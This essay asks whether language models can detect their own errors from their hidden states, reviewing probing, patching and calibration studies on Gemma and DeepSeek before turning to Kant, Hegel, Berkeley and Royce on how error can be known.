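# Can an AI System Detect and Model Its Own Errors from Its Own Representations?

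## What it means for a system to know its own errors

A system knows its own errors when it finds out that some of its representations of the world are wrong. A representation is a state of a system that stands for something and can be right or wrong about it. Detecting such errors is an old problem in philosophy because, as Kant noted, a mind that tries to compare a representation with its object can only compare it with other representations. In a language model, the representations are patterns of numbers, so researchers can now test part of the question by recording the numbers, altering them, and counting the model's mistakes.

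In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. If nobody corrected the model and it could not look anything up, it could detect these errors only from its own computation.

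Birthdays are hard for models because they follow no learnable pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model trained on that text, with no further training, to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Newer models still have trouble recalling facts. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, is 68%, achieved by Claude Fable 5.1.

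### Reading and changing a model's internal states

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a long vector of numbers, and every layer adds something to that vector, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026). The vector at one layer and one token position is called a hidden state. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, has 62 layers, and each of its hidden states has 5,376 numbers.

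From the final layer the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The logarithm of the probability it gave to a token it then produced is the token log-probability: zero would be certainty, and the more negative the value, the less the model favoured the token. For an answer of $n$ tokens researchers often take the mean,

$$L = \frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_n}{n},$$

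where $p_1$ is the probability the model gave to the first token of the answer, $p_2$ the probability it gave to the second once the first was in place, and so on. Without the averaging, long answers would look doubtful merely for being long.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so the same prompt always yields the same answer. Chat applications usually draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, which is how one prompt can produce three different birthdays. Under greedy decoding, the signal that picked the answer necessarily supports it, so the system would need a second, partly independent evaluation to have grounds for rejecting that answer.

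In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) gave 7,227 trivia questions to Gemma 3 27B, using greedy decoding. For each question, the model gave a short answer and picked one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In a new prompt, the researchers then showed it the question with its own answer and asked whether the answer was correct (Y or N). In a last prompt, they asked for the answer again.

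The researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's hidden states. They used the hidden state at the line break just after the answer, where the model can draw on the question and the answer but on nothing that comes later. The probes could predict from this one vector whether the verdict would be Y or N. This shows that the information is present in the hidden state but not that the model uses it, a caution that Zhang and colleagues also give.

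Two other techniques test whether the model uses the information by interfering with its computation. Steering adds a vector to the hidden states while the model runs. In a typical example, *Negative Before Positive* (2026) takes the difference between activations under two contrasting conditions, adds it in a later run, and checks whether the output shifts. Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run into another. Kumaran and colleagues first overwrote the answer in the verification prompt with averaged numbers, which left Gemma almost unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They then restored the original hidden state at one position at a time. Restoring it at the line break at layer 30 recovered about 74% of the lost ability. Restoring it at the next position recovered nothing at any layer, although probes could read the verdict there too.

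### One wrong answer and a pattern of many

An error belongs to one answer, whereas miscalibration belongs to a collection of them. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a system perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p,$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the system's answer, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Of the answers given at 80%, then, 80% are right. A wrong answer at 80% is no sign of miscalibration, since a calibrated system has to get a fifth of such answers wrong. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, add that the usual tests compare confidence with accuracy within groups of predictions, and so leave open whether the probability attached to any single answer is the correct one.

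The usual summary figure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ answers into bins $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

For example, a system might give twenty answers, ten with confidence 0.9 and ten with confidence 0.5. If six of the first group and five of the second are right, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.3 and 0. Each group contains half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of the two gaps, 0.15.

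That number measures how far a user can trust the confidence figures on average, but not whether they separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers measure this separation with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The example has 11 right and 9 wrong answers, which make 99 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 30 pairs (six right answers at 0.9 against five wrong ones at 0.5), and 49 pairs are ties. The AUROC is therefore (30 + 24.5)/99, or about 0.55, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

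A system can discriminate perfectly between its right and wrong answers and still be badly calibrated, or be well calibrated without discriminating at all. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a participant who reports 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one, which is perfect discrimination with terrible calibration. Gemma got 75.5% of the trivia questions right at its first attempt, so if it had reported 75.5% confidence every time, it would have been calibrated, but its reports would not have separated right answers from wrong ones. The model's actual signals lie between these extremes. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.74 and an ECE of 0.13, while its token log-probabilities had an AUROC of 0.76 and an ECE of 0.20, so the log-probabilities ranked answers slightly better but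 were less well calibrated.

*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that ECE depends on the number of bins. If eight of the ten answers at 0.5 had been right, two bins would give an ECE of 0.30, but one wide bin would give zero because the overconfidence and underconfidence would cancel. The same paper notes that uniformly high confidence produces a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high. For example, a system that is right 97% of the time and always reports 99% confidence has an ECE of 0.02, even though its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

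Miscalibration is the easier fault to repair when labeled data is available. Temperature scaling divides a network's raw scores by a single number, which engineers fit on a held-out validation set with known answers. All the calibration methods that Guo and colleagues compare need such a set. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that temperature scaling cannot lower accuracy, because the highest-scoring answer stays the same. With only two options, the ranking of answers by confidence across questions also stays the same. Temperature scaling makes confidence match accuracy on average without adding any information about which answers are wrong.

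### Sensitivity and bias

A yes-or-no verdict calls for different measures, which come from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how observers pick out signals from noise. Suppose each answer produces some internal amount of evidence that it is correct, with one bell curve for right answers and another, of equal width, for wrong ones. The observer says "correct" whenever the evidence passes a cutoff. Let $H$ be the share of right answers judged correct, and $F$ the share of wrong answers judged correct. Then

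$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(z(H) + z(F)\bigr),$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations of the normal curve. The sensitivity $d'$ is the distance between the two curves. The criterion $c$ locates the cutoff, and a negative value here means a lean towards "correct".

Gemma endorsed 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Kumaran and colleagues report a sensitivity of $d' = 1.67$ and a bias of $c = -1.34$ (the rounded percentages alone would give roughly 1.6 and −1.3). Much of the failure to reject wrong answers came from this bias toward endorsing answers. With the same sensitivity and a neutral cutoff, Gemma would have rejected about 80% of its wrong answers, but also about 20% of its right ones. Because right answers outnumbered wrong ones three to one, it would have caught some 1,400 errors and wrongly rejected some 1,100 right answers.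 Whether that trade is worth making depends on how much harm a missed error does, which sensitivity doesn't measure.

Benchmarks that reward abstention have the same ambiguity. Artificial Analysis (2025) defined the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience as the share of wrong answers among wrong answers and abstentions together. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate now listed, 4%. But a model that declined every question would score 0%, so a low rate can come from a good ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, a cautious cutoff for answering, or both.

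Task difficulty also confounds AUROC. When right and wrong answers rest on very different evidence, confidence separates them more easily, so a model can look better at judging itself merely because it is better at the task. Servajean and Servajean therefore recommend meta-$d'$, the task sensitivity an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing it by the model's actual sensitivity, $d'$, gives the fraction of the available evidence that reaches the ratings. This fraction ran from about 0.65 to 0.90 for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three simple classification tasks. In one comparison across tasks, Mistral had the higher fraction but DeepSeek had the higher AUROC.

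### Detecting, modelling, correcting and reporting

A system detects an error when it judges that a particular answer it gave is wrong. It models its errors when it represents more generally where it tends to go wrong, such as on the birthdays of people who are not famous, and it can do this before giving any answer. The Gemma experiment gives some evidence that the two also differ inside the model. Kumaran and colleagues sampled twenty responses to each question and counted the correct ones to estimate how reliably the model could answer it. The direction in the hidden states that predicted this reliability was almost exactly perpendicular to the direction that predicted the verdict on the answer given.

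Correcting an error also requires finding a better answer, and detecting the error did little to help Gemma do that. Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had judged wrong and 27% of those it had judged right. Only about a third of the changed answers became right, and the proportion was similar whether or not Gemma had flagged the error. Overall accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

Finally, a system can report less than its hidden states contain. The probe at the line break predicted Gemma's verdicts better than Gemma's stated confidence did, so the ten confidence classes carried only part of the information in the hidden states. A model can also express doubt because the phrase suits the context, even though nothing in its computation marks the answer as doubtful.

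It helps to ask whether a result shows that a system has information about an error, uses that information, reports it, or knows the error as its own. A probe can show that the information is present, and patching can show that the system uses it. Knowing the error as its own is the hardest to establish. Kumaran and colleagues also gave Gemma wrong answers written by another model, under the label "The candidate's answer". Gemma rejected these more readily than its own mistakes, with a $d'$ of 2.57 even for the most plausible ones. A system that can detect errors in anyone's answers may well catch its own without necessarily recognizing them as its own.

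### Three readings of "only its own representations"

Whether a system can find its errors from its own representations depends on what counts as its representations. The strictest definition includes only the hidden states from a single pass, in which the model processes the question and answer once and generates nothing further. In the birthday example, detection would then depend on whether the hidden state after "03-07" differs in some usable way from the state after a date the model had learned.

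A looser reading counts everything the system can generate and reread, including further samples, written reasoning, and a second look at its first answer. These add evidence. A person has only one date of birth, so the three different dates prove, without any outside record, that at least two are wrong. They do not prove that the third is right, and in this case it was also wrong. Agreement between the answers would not have been strong evidence that they were right either. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 every time, although the word has only one.

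Either of these can also describe a system trained on labelled feedback, meaning outside information about which of its answers or statements are right. Such a system may now use only its hidden states, but it learned what those states indicate from those labels. This feedback can have a large effect. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), training models on whether their own answers were correct raised the AUROC of their confidence to about 0.75; one 3-billion-parameter model had started at 0.60.

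Deployed models belong under this last reading. Their developers first train them on a large body of text, which does not mark the model's own answers as right or wrong, and then refine them with feedback, often human ratings. The feedback does not always help. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so developers who optimise for them reward guessing. Kumaran and colleagues cite work by Xie and colleagues in which fine-tuning on example answers preserved calibration, while reinforcement learning and training on preferences between answers made models overconfident. The version of Gemma 3 27B that Kumaran and colleagues tested is instruction-tuned, so its sensitivity of 1.67 is evidence about a system that people have already corrected. It does not show how much a system without that history could find out about its own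 errors.

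## Kant on comparing a representation with its object

The *Jäsche Logic*, a handbook that Gottlob Benjamin Jäsche compiled for Immanuel Kant in 1800, presents Kant's argument about a knower who tries to check its own cognitions with nobody to correct it. Cognitions are Kant's term for judgments and other representations that give knowledge of something. Truth is the agreement of a cognition with its object, so checking whether a cognition is true means comparing the two. But the knower can reach the object only by cognising it again. Kant concludes that a knower can judge only "whether my cognition of the object agrees with my cognition of the object", in the translation used by Vanzo in *Kant, Skepticism, and the Comparison Argument*.

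The ancients called this circle a diallelus. Kant compares it to a court case in which someone calls an unknown witness, who tries to establish his own credibility by vouching for the honesty of the person who called him.

Jäsche's handbook is not a very reliable record of Kant's views, but a transcript of lectures that Kant gave just after finishing the *Critique of Pure Reason* has the same argument in the same terms. Vanzo reconstructs it roughly as follows:

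1. Truth is the agreement of a cognition with its object.
2. To establish whether a cognition agrees with its object, one must compare them.
3. Nobody can compare a cognition with its object.
4. So nobody can establish which cognitions are true.

The argument applies only to judgments about the world that rest on experience, such as "that tower is round". We can prove that all humans are animals just by analysing the concept of a human, without comparing a representation with its object.

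In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, revised in 1787), Kant accepts that truth is the agreement of a cognition with its object. He calls this the nominal definition of truth (A58/B82, the page numbers in the first and second editions), because it explains what the word means without supplying a test for which cognitions are true. He also thinks a universal test is impossible, since a true cognition has to agree with its own particular object, and a test that worked for every cognition would have to ignore the differences between objects. Logic supplies only a necessary condition for truth, that a cognition must not contradict itself. Each of DeepSeek's three birthdays for one man meets this condition alone, although together they contradict one another.

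On Vanzo's account, a representation cannot be compared with its object even when people check a statement by looking. Someone who doubts that a distant tower is round can walk up to it, but looking settles nothing until they form a further judgment, such as "the tower has corners". Like the unknown witness, that judgment may itself be unreliable, because the observer could be dreaming or misreading what they see.

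Vanzo argues that Kant did not think agreement with other judgments was enough to justify a judgment. Kant admired the system of Christian Wolff, the most influential German philosopher of the previous generation, as a model of order, but still found false principles and fallacious proofs in it.

Philosophers have drawn different conclusions from the circle. The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus accepted that people cannot tell true judgments from false ones. Hilary Putnam found that unacceptable and gave up the idea that truth is correspondence with reality. Many scholars think Kant gave it up too. Vanzo disagrees, and counts at least eleven sentences from 1781 onwards in which Kant describes truth as agreement with the object. On his reading, Kant thought that comparing a representation with its object is possible because objects in space do not exist independently of the mind.

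### Two Kantian dualisms

"Kantian dualism" can mean the distinction between sensibility and understanding or the distinction between appearances and things in themselves, and each relates to error in a different way.

Kant treats sensibility and understanding as the two basic sources of knowledge. Sensibility is the capacity to receive representations, and it supplies intuitions, which are representations of particular things in space and time. Understanding is the capacity to think of an object by means of those representations, and it supplies concepts. Kant calls the most basic concepts, such as cause and substance, categories. According to Polt's *The Role of Self-Knowledge in the Critique of Pure Reason*, rationalists had treated true knowing as active and empiricists had treated it as passive, whereas for Kant it always involves both. An intuition without a concept does not yet represent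 any definite object, so it cannot be right or wrong about one.

Kant distinguishes appearances from things in themselves, which are things as they exist independently of human sensibility. He holds that space and time are forms of that sensibility and do not belong to things in themselves. In his view, objects in space and time are appearances, and people can know only appearances. He calls this doctrine transcendental idealism.

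Kant's distinction between appearances and things in themselves differs from the everyday contrast between how something looks and how it is, though the two are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Transcendental Idealism* explains the difference with a rainbow. The coloured band is how the rainbow looks, and drops of water with certain sizes and positions are what is there. But the drops are in space, so they are still appearances in Kant's sense. Someone who learns about the drops has corrected an ordinary mistake without learning anything about things in themselves.

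Scholars disagree about what the distinction means. Allison (2011), in *Transcendental Realism, Empirical Realism and Transcendental Idealism*, describes the two usual readings. On the two-object reading, appearances and things in themselves are different things. On the two-aspect reading, which Allison has long represented, they are two sides of the same ordinary objects. The choice of reading affects whether there could be errors that nobody could detect.

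Two-object readers are often phenomenalists, who hold that objects in space exist at least partly in virtue of the contents of experience. This experience cannot be just one person's, because a tower that looks round to one observer and square to another would then have contradictory shapes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sketches a version that relies on "universal experience", roughly the most unified and lawful account of objects in space and time that everybody's perceptions together support. An observer who calls the tower round is wrong if it is square in that account. The whole account could not be wrong about the tower's shape, because the tower has its shape in virtue of the account. So every error about objects in space is detectable in principle. But no single observer has everybody's perceptions, so someone could hold a false belief for life even though the full account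 would correct it.

On the two-aspect reading, a more serious error is possible. If the tower that people perceive as spatial is not spatial in itself, every perception of it seems to misrepresent it, and no further perception could reveal the error because they all share it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenalist Identity Readings and the Problem of Illusion* offers two replies for readers who combine phenomenalism with the claim that appearances and things in themselves are the same objects. They can say that an object has a perceivable property only because universal experience represents it that way, which rules out a mismatch. Or they can accept the mismatch and call it transcendental illusion, as distinct from empirical illusion, in which one person's perception conflicts with universal experience. On this second reply, no human could discover the error, and Kant's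 denial that space is an illusion applies only to empirical illusion.

Other two-aspect readers avoid admitting that perception gets the tower in itself wrong. For Allison, to speak of a thing in itself is to consider an object apart from the specifically human conditions of knowing it. On this reading, there is no fact about how the tower is from no standpoint at all, so perception cannot get such a fact wrong. James Van Cleve objects that he does not become barefoot when someone considers him apart from his shoes. Likewise, considering the tower apart from space does not make it non-spatial.

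Rae Langton takes things in themselves to be substances with intrinsic properties, and holds that people know only the substances' extrinsic properties, which depend on relations to other things. A person can be ignorant of the tower's intrinsic properties without being wrong about its relations, so on her reading the undetectable error is ignorance instead. Unlike the other readings, hers seems to me to explain without paradox how representations can fall short unnoticed, but it fits some of the text badly, since Kant also denies that space is a relation among things in themselves.

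### How ordinary errors come to light

Whichever reading is right, Kant thinks that people find ordinary errors from within experience. He places error in judgment, and holds that the senses do not err, because they do not judge (A293/B350). For example, a square tower may look round from far away. That look is not false, but an observer who judges that the tower is round makes an error.

The observer can first check how her perceptions connect. Kant uses this test to separate waking experience from dreams. In the *Prolegomena*, his shorter restatement of the *Critique*, he says that representations can be of the same quality in both, but differ in whether they are connected according to rules. As the observer walks towards the tower, corners appear. If the tower had been round, it would have had to grow corners during her walk, and nothing she knows of could have caused that. If it was square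 all along, optics explains the change, because the corners are too small to see at a distance.

She might still insist that she watched the tower change. In the Second Analogy, the part of the *Critique* in which he argues that every event has a cause, Kant points out that perceptions always follow one another, even when their object stays the same. Someone looking over a house can start at the roof or at the ground, so the order of the perceptions depends on how they look. But someone watching a ship drift downstream has to see it upstream first, because the current fixes the order of the ship's positions. The tower is like the house. Its corners disappear if the observer walks away and come back if she turns round, so the order of her perceptions depends on her own movement. Reversibility is only a sign of this, since a crew can also tow a ship back upstream. She has no rule by which the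 tower's earlier state led to the later one, so she can't count the change as an event in the tower.

Finally, she can ask somebody else. Kant treats the possibility of sharing a judgment as an outer test of it, because if people agree despite their differences, there is a presumption that the object explains their agreement (A820–821/B848–849). Agreement is good evidence only where the judges' mistakes would have different causes, so someone at the foot of the tower would be a good person to ask. A companion beside her would be little help, since the tower looks round to both of them for the same optical reason.

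Vanzo condenses most of this into a criterion of empirical truth, leaving out agreement with other people for simplicity. To meet it, a judgment must rest on the senses and must not imply objects that no one could experience, such as objects outside time. It must also describe an event that one could infer, by the causal law, from other judgments that meet those two conditions. On Vanzo's reading, Kant compares a cognition with its object by checking the judgment against these other judgments.

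This gets the observer further than the court got with its witness, because she cannot choose what she will see at the tower, so what she sees can contradict her judgment. But a set of judgments could meet all the conditions and still be false as a whole, as in a dream that followed the laws of nature for a lifetime. Kant rules this out by holding that objects in space conform to the laws of experience because they are appearances, and Vanzo says the criterion is valid only if transcendental idealism is true. Someone who thinks the tower exists independently of minds can use the criterion to find conflicts among judgments, but it doesn't guarantee that the remaining judgments are true.

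The principle that every event has some cause also has a practical limit, because the observer cannot infer from it which causes produce which effects. To decide which of her two judgments about the tower to give up, she relied on optics, which people learn from experience and can get wrong.

### What a knower can know of itself

Kant denies that a knower can do better with its own states, even though these are not outside it. Inner sense, the capacity to perceive one's own states in time, is as passive as outer sense. It delivers intuitions, which the understanding still has to bring under concepts. Kant concludes at B152–159 that people know themselves only as they appear to themselves. Polt infers that self-knowledge is neither more nor less certain than other empirical knowledge. Someone who judges that she was angry when she was afraid has gone wrong at the same step as the observer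 of the tower.

Kant separates inner sense from apperception, the capacity to attach "I think" to any of one's representations. Apperception unites those representations into one experience, but it has no content of its own. Through it, a thinker is aware that she exists but learns nothing about what she is. Later philosophers describe some thoughts of this kind as immune to error through misidentification, meaning the thinker cannot be wrong about whose thoughts they are.

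Some of Kant's predecessors argued from "I think" that the I must be a substance that lasts, because it is always the subject of its thoughts and never a property of anything else. Kant calls such inferences paralogisms, or fallacies. Every thought has an I as its subject, but this is a fact about the form of thinking and does not show what does the thinking.

In the first edition, Kant illustrates this with elastic balls. A ball that strikes another in a straight line can pass on all its motion. Suppose that substances could likewise pass their states, and the consciousness of them, down a series. The last substance would be conscious of all the earlier states as its own, although they had belonged to other substances. Introspection could not expose the mistake, since everything would seem to the last substance exactly as if it had been there from the start.

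The Refutation of Idealism, which Kant added in the second edition at B274–279, goes further and makes knowledge of one's own states depend on knowledge of other things. Its target is Descartes, for whom a person is certain at first only of her own existence and has to infer that anything else exists. In outline:

1. A person is aware of her own existence in time, and so of an order among her states.
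2. To fix that order she needs something lasting against which to place them.
3. Nothing in inner sense lasts. Her perceptions are in constant flux, and she cannot perceive time itself.
4. So the lasting thing must be in space, and it must be an actual thing outside her, not merely her representation of one.
5. So her awareness of her states in time depends on perceiving things outside her.

For instance, she may remember hearing a bell and seeing the tower's corners. She has both memories now, and neither has to include a date. She can put them in order if she recalls that the sun was lower when the bell rang. Kant mentions the motion of the sun relative to objects on earth. Polt adds that the argument requires only an outer world whose objects she can treat as persisting independently of her momentary perceptions, not any one indestructible object.

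Even if the argument works, it does not show that any particular perception is accurate. Kant grants that people dream and suffer delusions, and he says they must use the test of lawful connection to find out when this is happening.

Barry Stroud raised a general objection to arguments of this type in 1968. These arguments start from something the sceptic accepts, such as that people have experience or speak a language, and claim that it would be impossible unless some further statement about the world were true. Stroud replied that it always seems enough that people *believe* the further statement, or that things appear as if it were true. In the Refutation, this objection applies to the fourth step. The observer has to take the sun to be a lasting thing to put her memories in order, but she could order them just as well if she were dreaming of a sun that moved regularly.

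A phenomenalist reader of Kant has an answer to Stroud's objection. If objects in space exist in virtue of suitably unified experience, then showing that a person's experience must have that unity is enough to show that they exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reading of the Refutation along these lines. But this answer weakens the conclusion, because the objects it establishes are not independent of experience in the way the sceptic was asking about. I think Stroud's objection succeeds against anyone who wants that independence.

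The phenomenalist answer also faces an older objection. F. H. Jacobi, a contemporary of Kant's, complained that he could not enter Kant's system without assuming things in themselves and could not remain in it with that assumption. Kant says that objects produce representations by affecting the senses, and Jacobi asked which objects these are. If they are things in themselves, Kant is applying the category of cause to things he says people can know nothing about. If they are appearances, the tower helps to cause the experiences that its existence depends on, and so helps to cause itself.

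Kant can reply to the charge about things in themselves by distinguishing thinking from knowing. The categories apply in thought to any object, and only knowledge requires intuition. He can therefore think of things in themselves as affecting the senses without contradicting himself, although this does not explain what entitles him to assert that they do. Two-aspect readers can reply to the charge about appearances that if the tower and the thing in itself are one object, the tower need not owe its existence to the experiences it causes. But that reply gives up the phenomenalism that answered Stroud, so it seems that we could again have to believe in outer objects without there being any. Hegel avoided the choice by placing the standard of comparison within consciousness.

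M. Beatrice Fazi and Shane Denson have a related dispute about language models. In *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, Fazi (2025) holds that a model has no direct access to the external world but builds its own representational reality, which has the unity of a structure rather than of a self. Denson objects in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme* that there is only one world and that models intervene in it. He draws on Donald Davidson, who argued that we can recognise something as language only if we can already translate part of it, so there can be no wholly separate conceptual schemes. As Fazi reports Denson's argument, people who call an output a hallucination already assume that it concerns a world they share with the model. She answers that the error exists only for human interpreters, and that for the model, outputs are true insofar as they cohere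 with its encodings. On her view, the only error about the birthday for DeepSeek to detect was the conflict among its three dates. Kant's judgment of Wolff counts against her, since a coherent system can still be false. On Denson's view, DeepSeek did make an error about the birthday, because the question was about a particular man, but his view does not explain how the model could find it. DeepSeek was answering from memory and could only produce another date, while Kant's observer could walk to the tower and see something she had not chosen to see.

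## Berkeley, Hegel and Royce on how error is possible

Kant's observer could correct herself because she could not choose what she would see at the tower. Seventy years before the *Critique*, the Irish philosopher George Berkeley relied on the same fact to defend the theory in *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710). Berkeley holds that people perceive only ideas, his word for whatever is immediately present to a mind. On his view, an apple or a tower is a collection of ideas and exists only while some mind perceives it. There is then no object outside all minds for a perception to match, so Berkeley has to explain what could make a perception false.

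He answers in sections 29 to 33 by distinguishing ideas of sense from ideas of imagination. Someone who opens her eyes in daylight can't choose what to see, but she can choose what to imagine. Ideas of sense are also livelier than imagined ones, and they follow one another in a steady, coherent order. Berkeley calls the rules of this order laws of nature, and thinks people learn them by experience, for example that food nourishes and fire warms. He calls the involuntary, vivid and orderly ideas real things, and the others images of things. In section 34 he considers the objection that his view makes the sun and stars imaginary. He replies that real things still differ from imaginary ones, though both are ideas.

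Vividness is the weakest of these tests because a nightmare can be vivid, so Berkeley relies mainly on coherence. In *Three Dialogues between Hylas and Philonous* (1713), his spokesman Philonous says that people could recognise even a lively dream as a dream because it does not connect with what happened before and after it.

In the third dialogue, Hylas asks how anyone can be mistaken in thinking that an oar is crooked when one end is in the water. Philonous answers that the rower is right that what he sees is crooked. He is mistaken if he infers that the oar will still look crooked when he lifts it out, or that it would feel crooked to his hand. His error is a wrong expectation about further ideas. Philonous says the same about a square tower that looks round from far away.

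But even if the rower never lifts the oar, and so never has the perceptions that would conflict with his expectation, the expectation is still wrong. Berkeley can explain this because he thinks God produces the ideas of sense by fixed rules, and those rules settle what the rower would have felt. Anyone who leaves God out needs something else to make the untested expectation false. And if the rower does lift the oar, he has to remember what he expected, or he will see a straight oar without noticing his mistake. Josiah Royce later built an argument on both difficulties.

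### Hegel's internal standard

G. W. F. Hegel thought that philosophers who worried about whether the mind can reach its object had started from a mistaken view of cognition. In the *Introduction* to his *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), he says they treat it as an instrument for getting hold of reality, or as a medium through which reality reaches them. They fear that the instrument alters the thing, and hope to find out how and subtract the alteration. Hegel replies that subtracting everything the instrument contributed would leave them with the thing as it was before they knew anything about it.

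He still wants to test claims to knowledge, and a test needs a standard. If the examiner brings one, the person under examination need not accept it. If the examiner merely insists on it, the other person can insist on the opposite with as much right. Hegel therefore looks for the standard in the consciousness he is examining:

1. A consciousness is aware of an object, and distinguishes the object from its awareness of it.
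2. It therefore has in view both the object as it takes it to be in itself and its own knowledge of the object.
3. It can compare them, using the object as it takes it to be in itself as the standard.
4. If they do not match, it has to change its knowledge. But the object was the object of that knowledge, so the object changes too. What the consciousness took for the thing in itself turns out to have been only the thing as it knew it.
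5. The test therefore examines the standard along with the knowledge.

An example from the first chapter of the *Phenomenology* illustrates the fourth step. Someone believes that the surest knowledge is of the bare particular in front of her, here and now. Asked what "now" is, she writes down "Now is night." At noon the sentence is no longer true, though a truth should lose nothing by being written down. She meant one particular moment, but "now" applies to every moment in turn. Her knowledge therefore fails to match its object, and she also loses the object itself, a particular that she could grasp without any general term. In the next chapter she tries again with a different sort of object, a thing with general properties, such as a grain of salt that is white and cubical.

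Hegel sees that this may look like Kant's circle again, since a consciousness seems unable to get past the object as it knows it to the object in itself. He replies that it doesn't have to, because it already distinguishes the two. Baillie (1901), in *The Origin and Significance of Hegel's Logic*, points out that Hegel takes this distinction from ordinary thinking without close scrutiny, partly because he wants to examine ordinary knowledge.

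That reply explains how a mind could find that it disagrees with itself. A mind that finds a conflict between its knowledge and its standard can conclude that at least one of them is wrong. But it can also be wrong without any such conflict. If a person mistakenly believed that the tower was round, and took roundness to be whatever looks round from her window, her belief would meet her own standard every time she checked.

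Hegel would say she can't stay there. He thinks each failure has a definite content that leads to the next attempt, and that the series continues until knowledge and object correspond. This process would expose every falsehood only if every false view contained a conflict that its holder must eventually run into. That is at least arguable for the general conceptions of knowing that Hegel examines, but implausible for single facts. "Adam Kalai was born on 3 July" is self-consistent and, for most people, consistent with everything else they believe, so reflecting on it would not lead them to the correct date, which is in autumn.

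The consciousness being examined notices that its view has broken down, but it does not see how its new object arose from the failure of the old one. Hegel says this happens "behind the back of consciousness", where only the philosopher looking on can follow it and explain why the view broke down.

### Coherence as a test of truth

For both Berkeley and Hegel, a mind can check its ideas only against one another. Some later idealists, including Harold Joachim, concluded that truth itself is coherence, so a belief is true if it belongs to a sufficiently complete and coherent system. Bertrand Russell objected in 1907 that people can also build coherent systems around falsehoods. Bishop Stubbs died in his bed, but a novelist could write a consistent history in which he was hanged for murder. An idealist can answer that the system has to include what people actually experience, but then it is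 experience, which the system did not make up, that excludes the novel.

Coherence can still be evidence of truth. Clarence Irving Lewis, who had been Royce's student, compared it to the agreement of unreliable witnesses who tell the same story without having talked to each other. The size of the effect is easy to work out for birthdays. Suppose two people each name a date for the same man, each is right with probability $r$, and each otherwise picks at random among the 364 wrong dates. If their errors are independent, then

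$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{they agree}) = \frac{r^2}{r^2 + (1-r)^2/364}.$$

With $r = 0.1$, this comes to about 82%, although either person alone is right only 10% of the time. If both guess, $r$ is 1/365, and the date they agree on also has a 1/365 chance of being right. If the second person copies the first, they always agree but are still right only 10% of the time. Coherence therefore makes beliefs more likely to be true only if each is already more reliable than a guess, and only to the extent that they do not come from one another. A mind that knows only that its beliefs agree does not know whether either condition holds.

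### Royce's argument from error

The American idealist Josiah Royce at first explained error as a kind of conflict. According to *Josiah Royce's Absolute Semiotics* (Dillabough, 2024), his 1878 dissertation held that no judgment is wrong by itself, because each judgment makes its own object. On this view, errors arise when the consequences of judgments clash, either for one person or between people, and so get in the way of what people are trying to do.

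By 1885 Royce wanted to know how two judgments could be about the same thing at all. Royce (1885), in *The Religious Aspect of Philosophy*, devotes a chapter called "The Possibility of Error" to the question. In outline, he argues as follows:

1. Errors exist. Anyone who denies this has to say that people who believe in error are mistaken, and that would be an error.
2. A judgment is in error only if it disagrees with the object it intends. A claim about the penholder in this room is not false because a penholder in the next room is different.
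3. To intend an object, a thinker must know which object it is.
4. A judgment that fully knows its object cannot miss it, and a judgment that knows nothing of an object is not about it.
5. If a judgment knows its object partly, then, taken by itself, it has for its object only as much as the thinker has in mind, and it agrees with that.
6. So no judgment taken by itself can be an error.
7. So an error must belong to a wider thought, which contains both the judgment and its intended object and recognises that they disagree.
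8. Endlessly many errors are possible about any stick or snowflake, and each of them was false before anyone made it.
9. So there is an actual, infinite thought that contains all truths and all errors.

Royce calls this thought the Absolute, and also God, though he does not mean a creator. His argument depends mostly on premises 3 to 5. A shooter can choose a target and miss it, because choosing it and hitting it are separate acts. But a thinker seems to choose an object only by knowing it, and it is hard to see how the same knowledge could be enough to pick out the object but not enough to judge it correctly.

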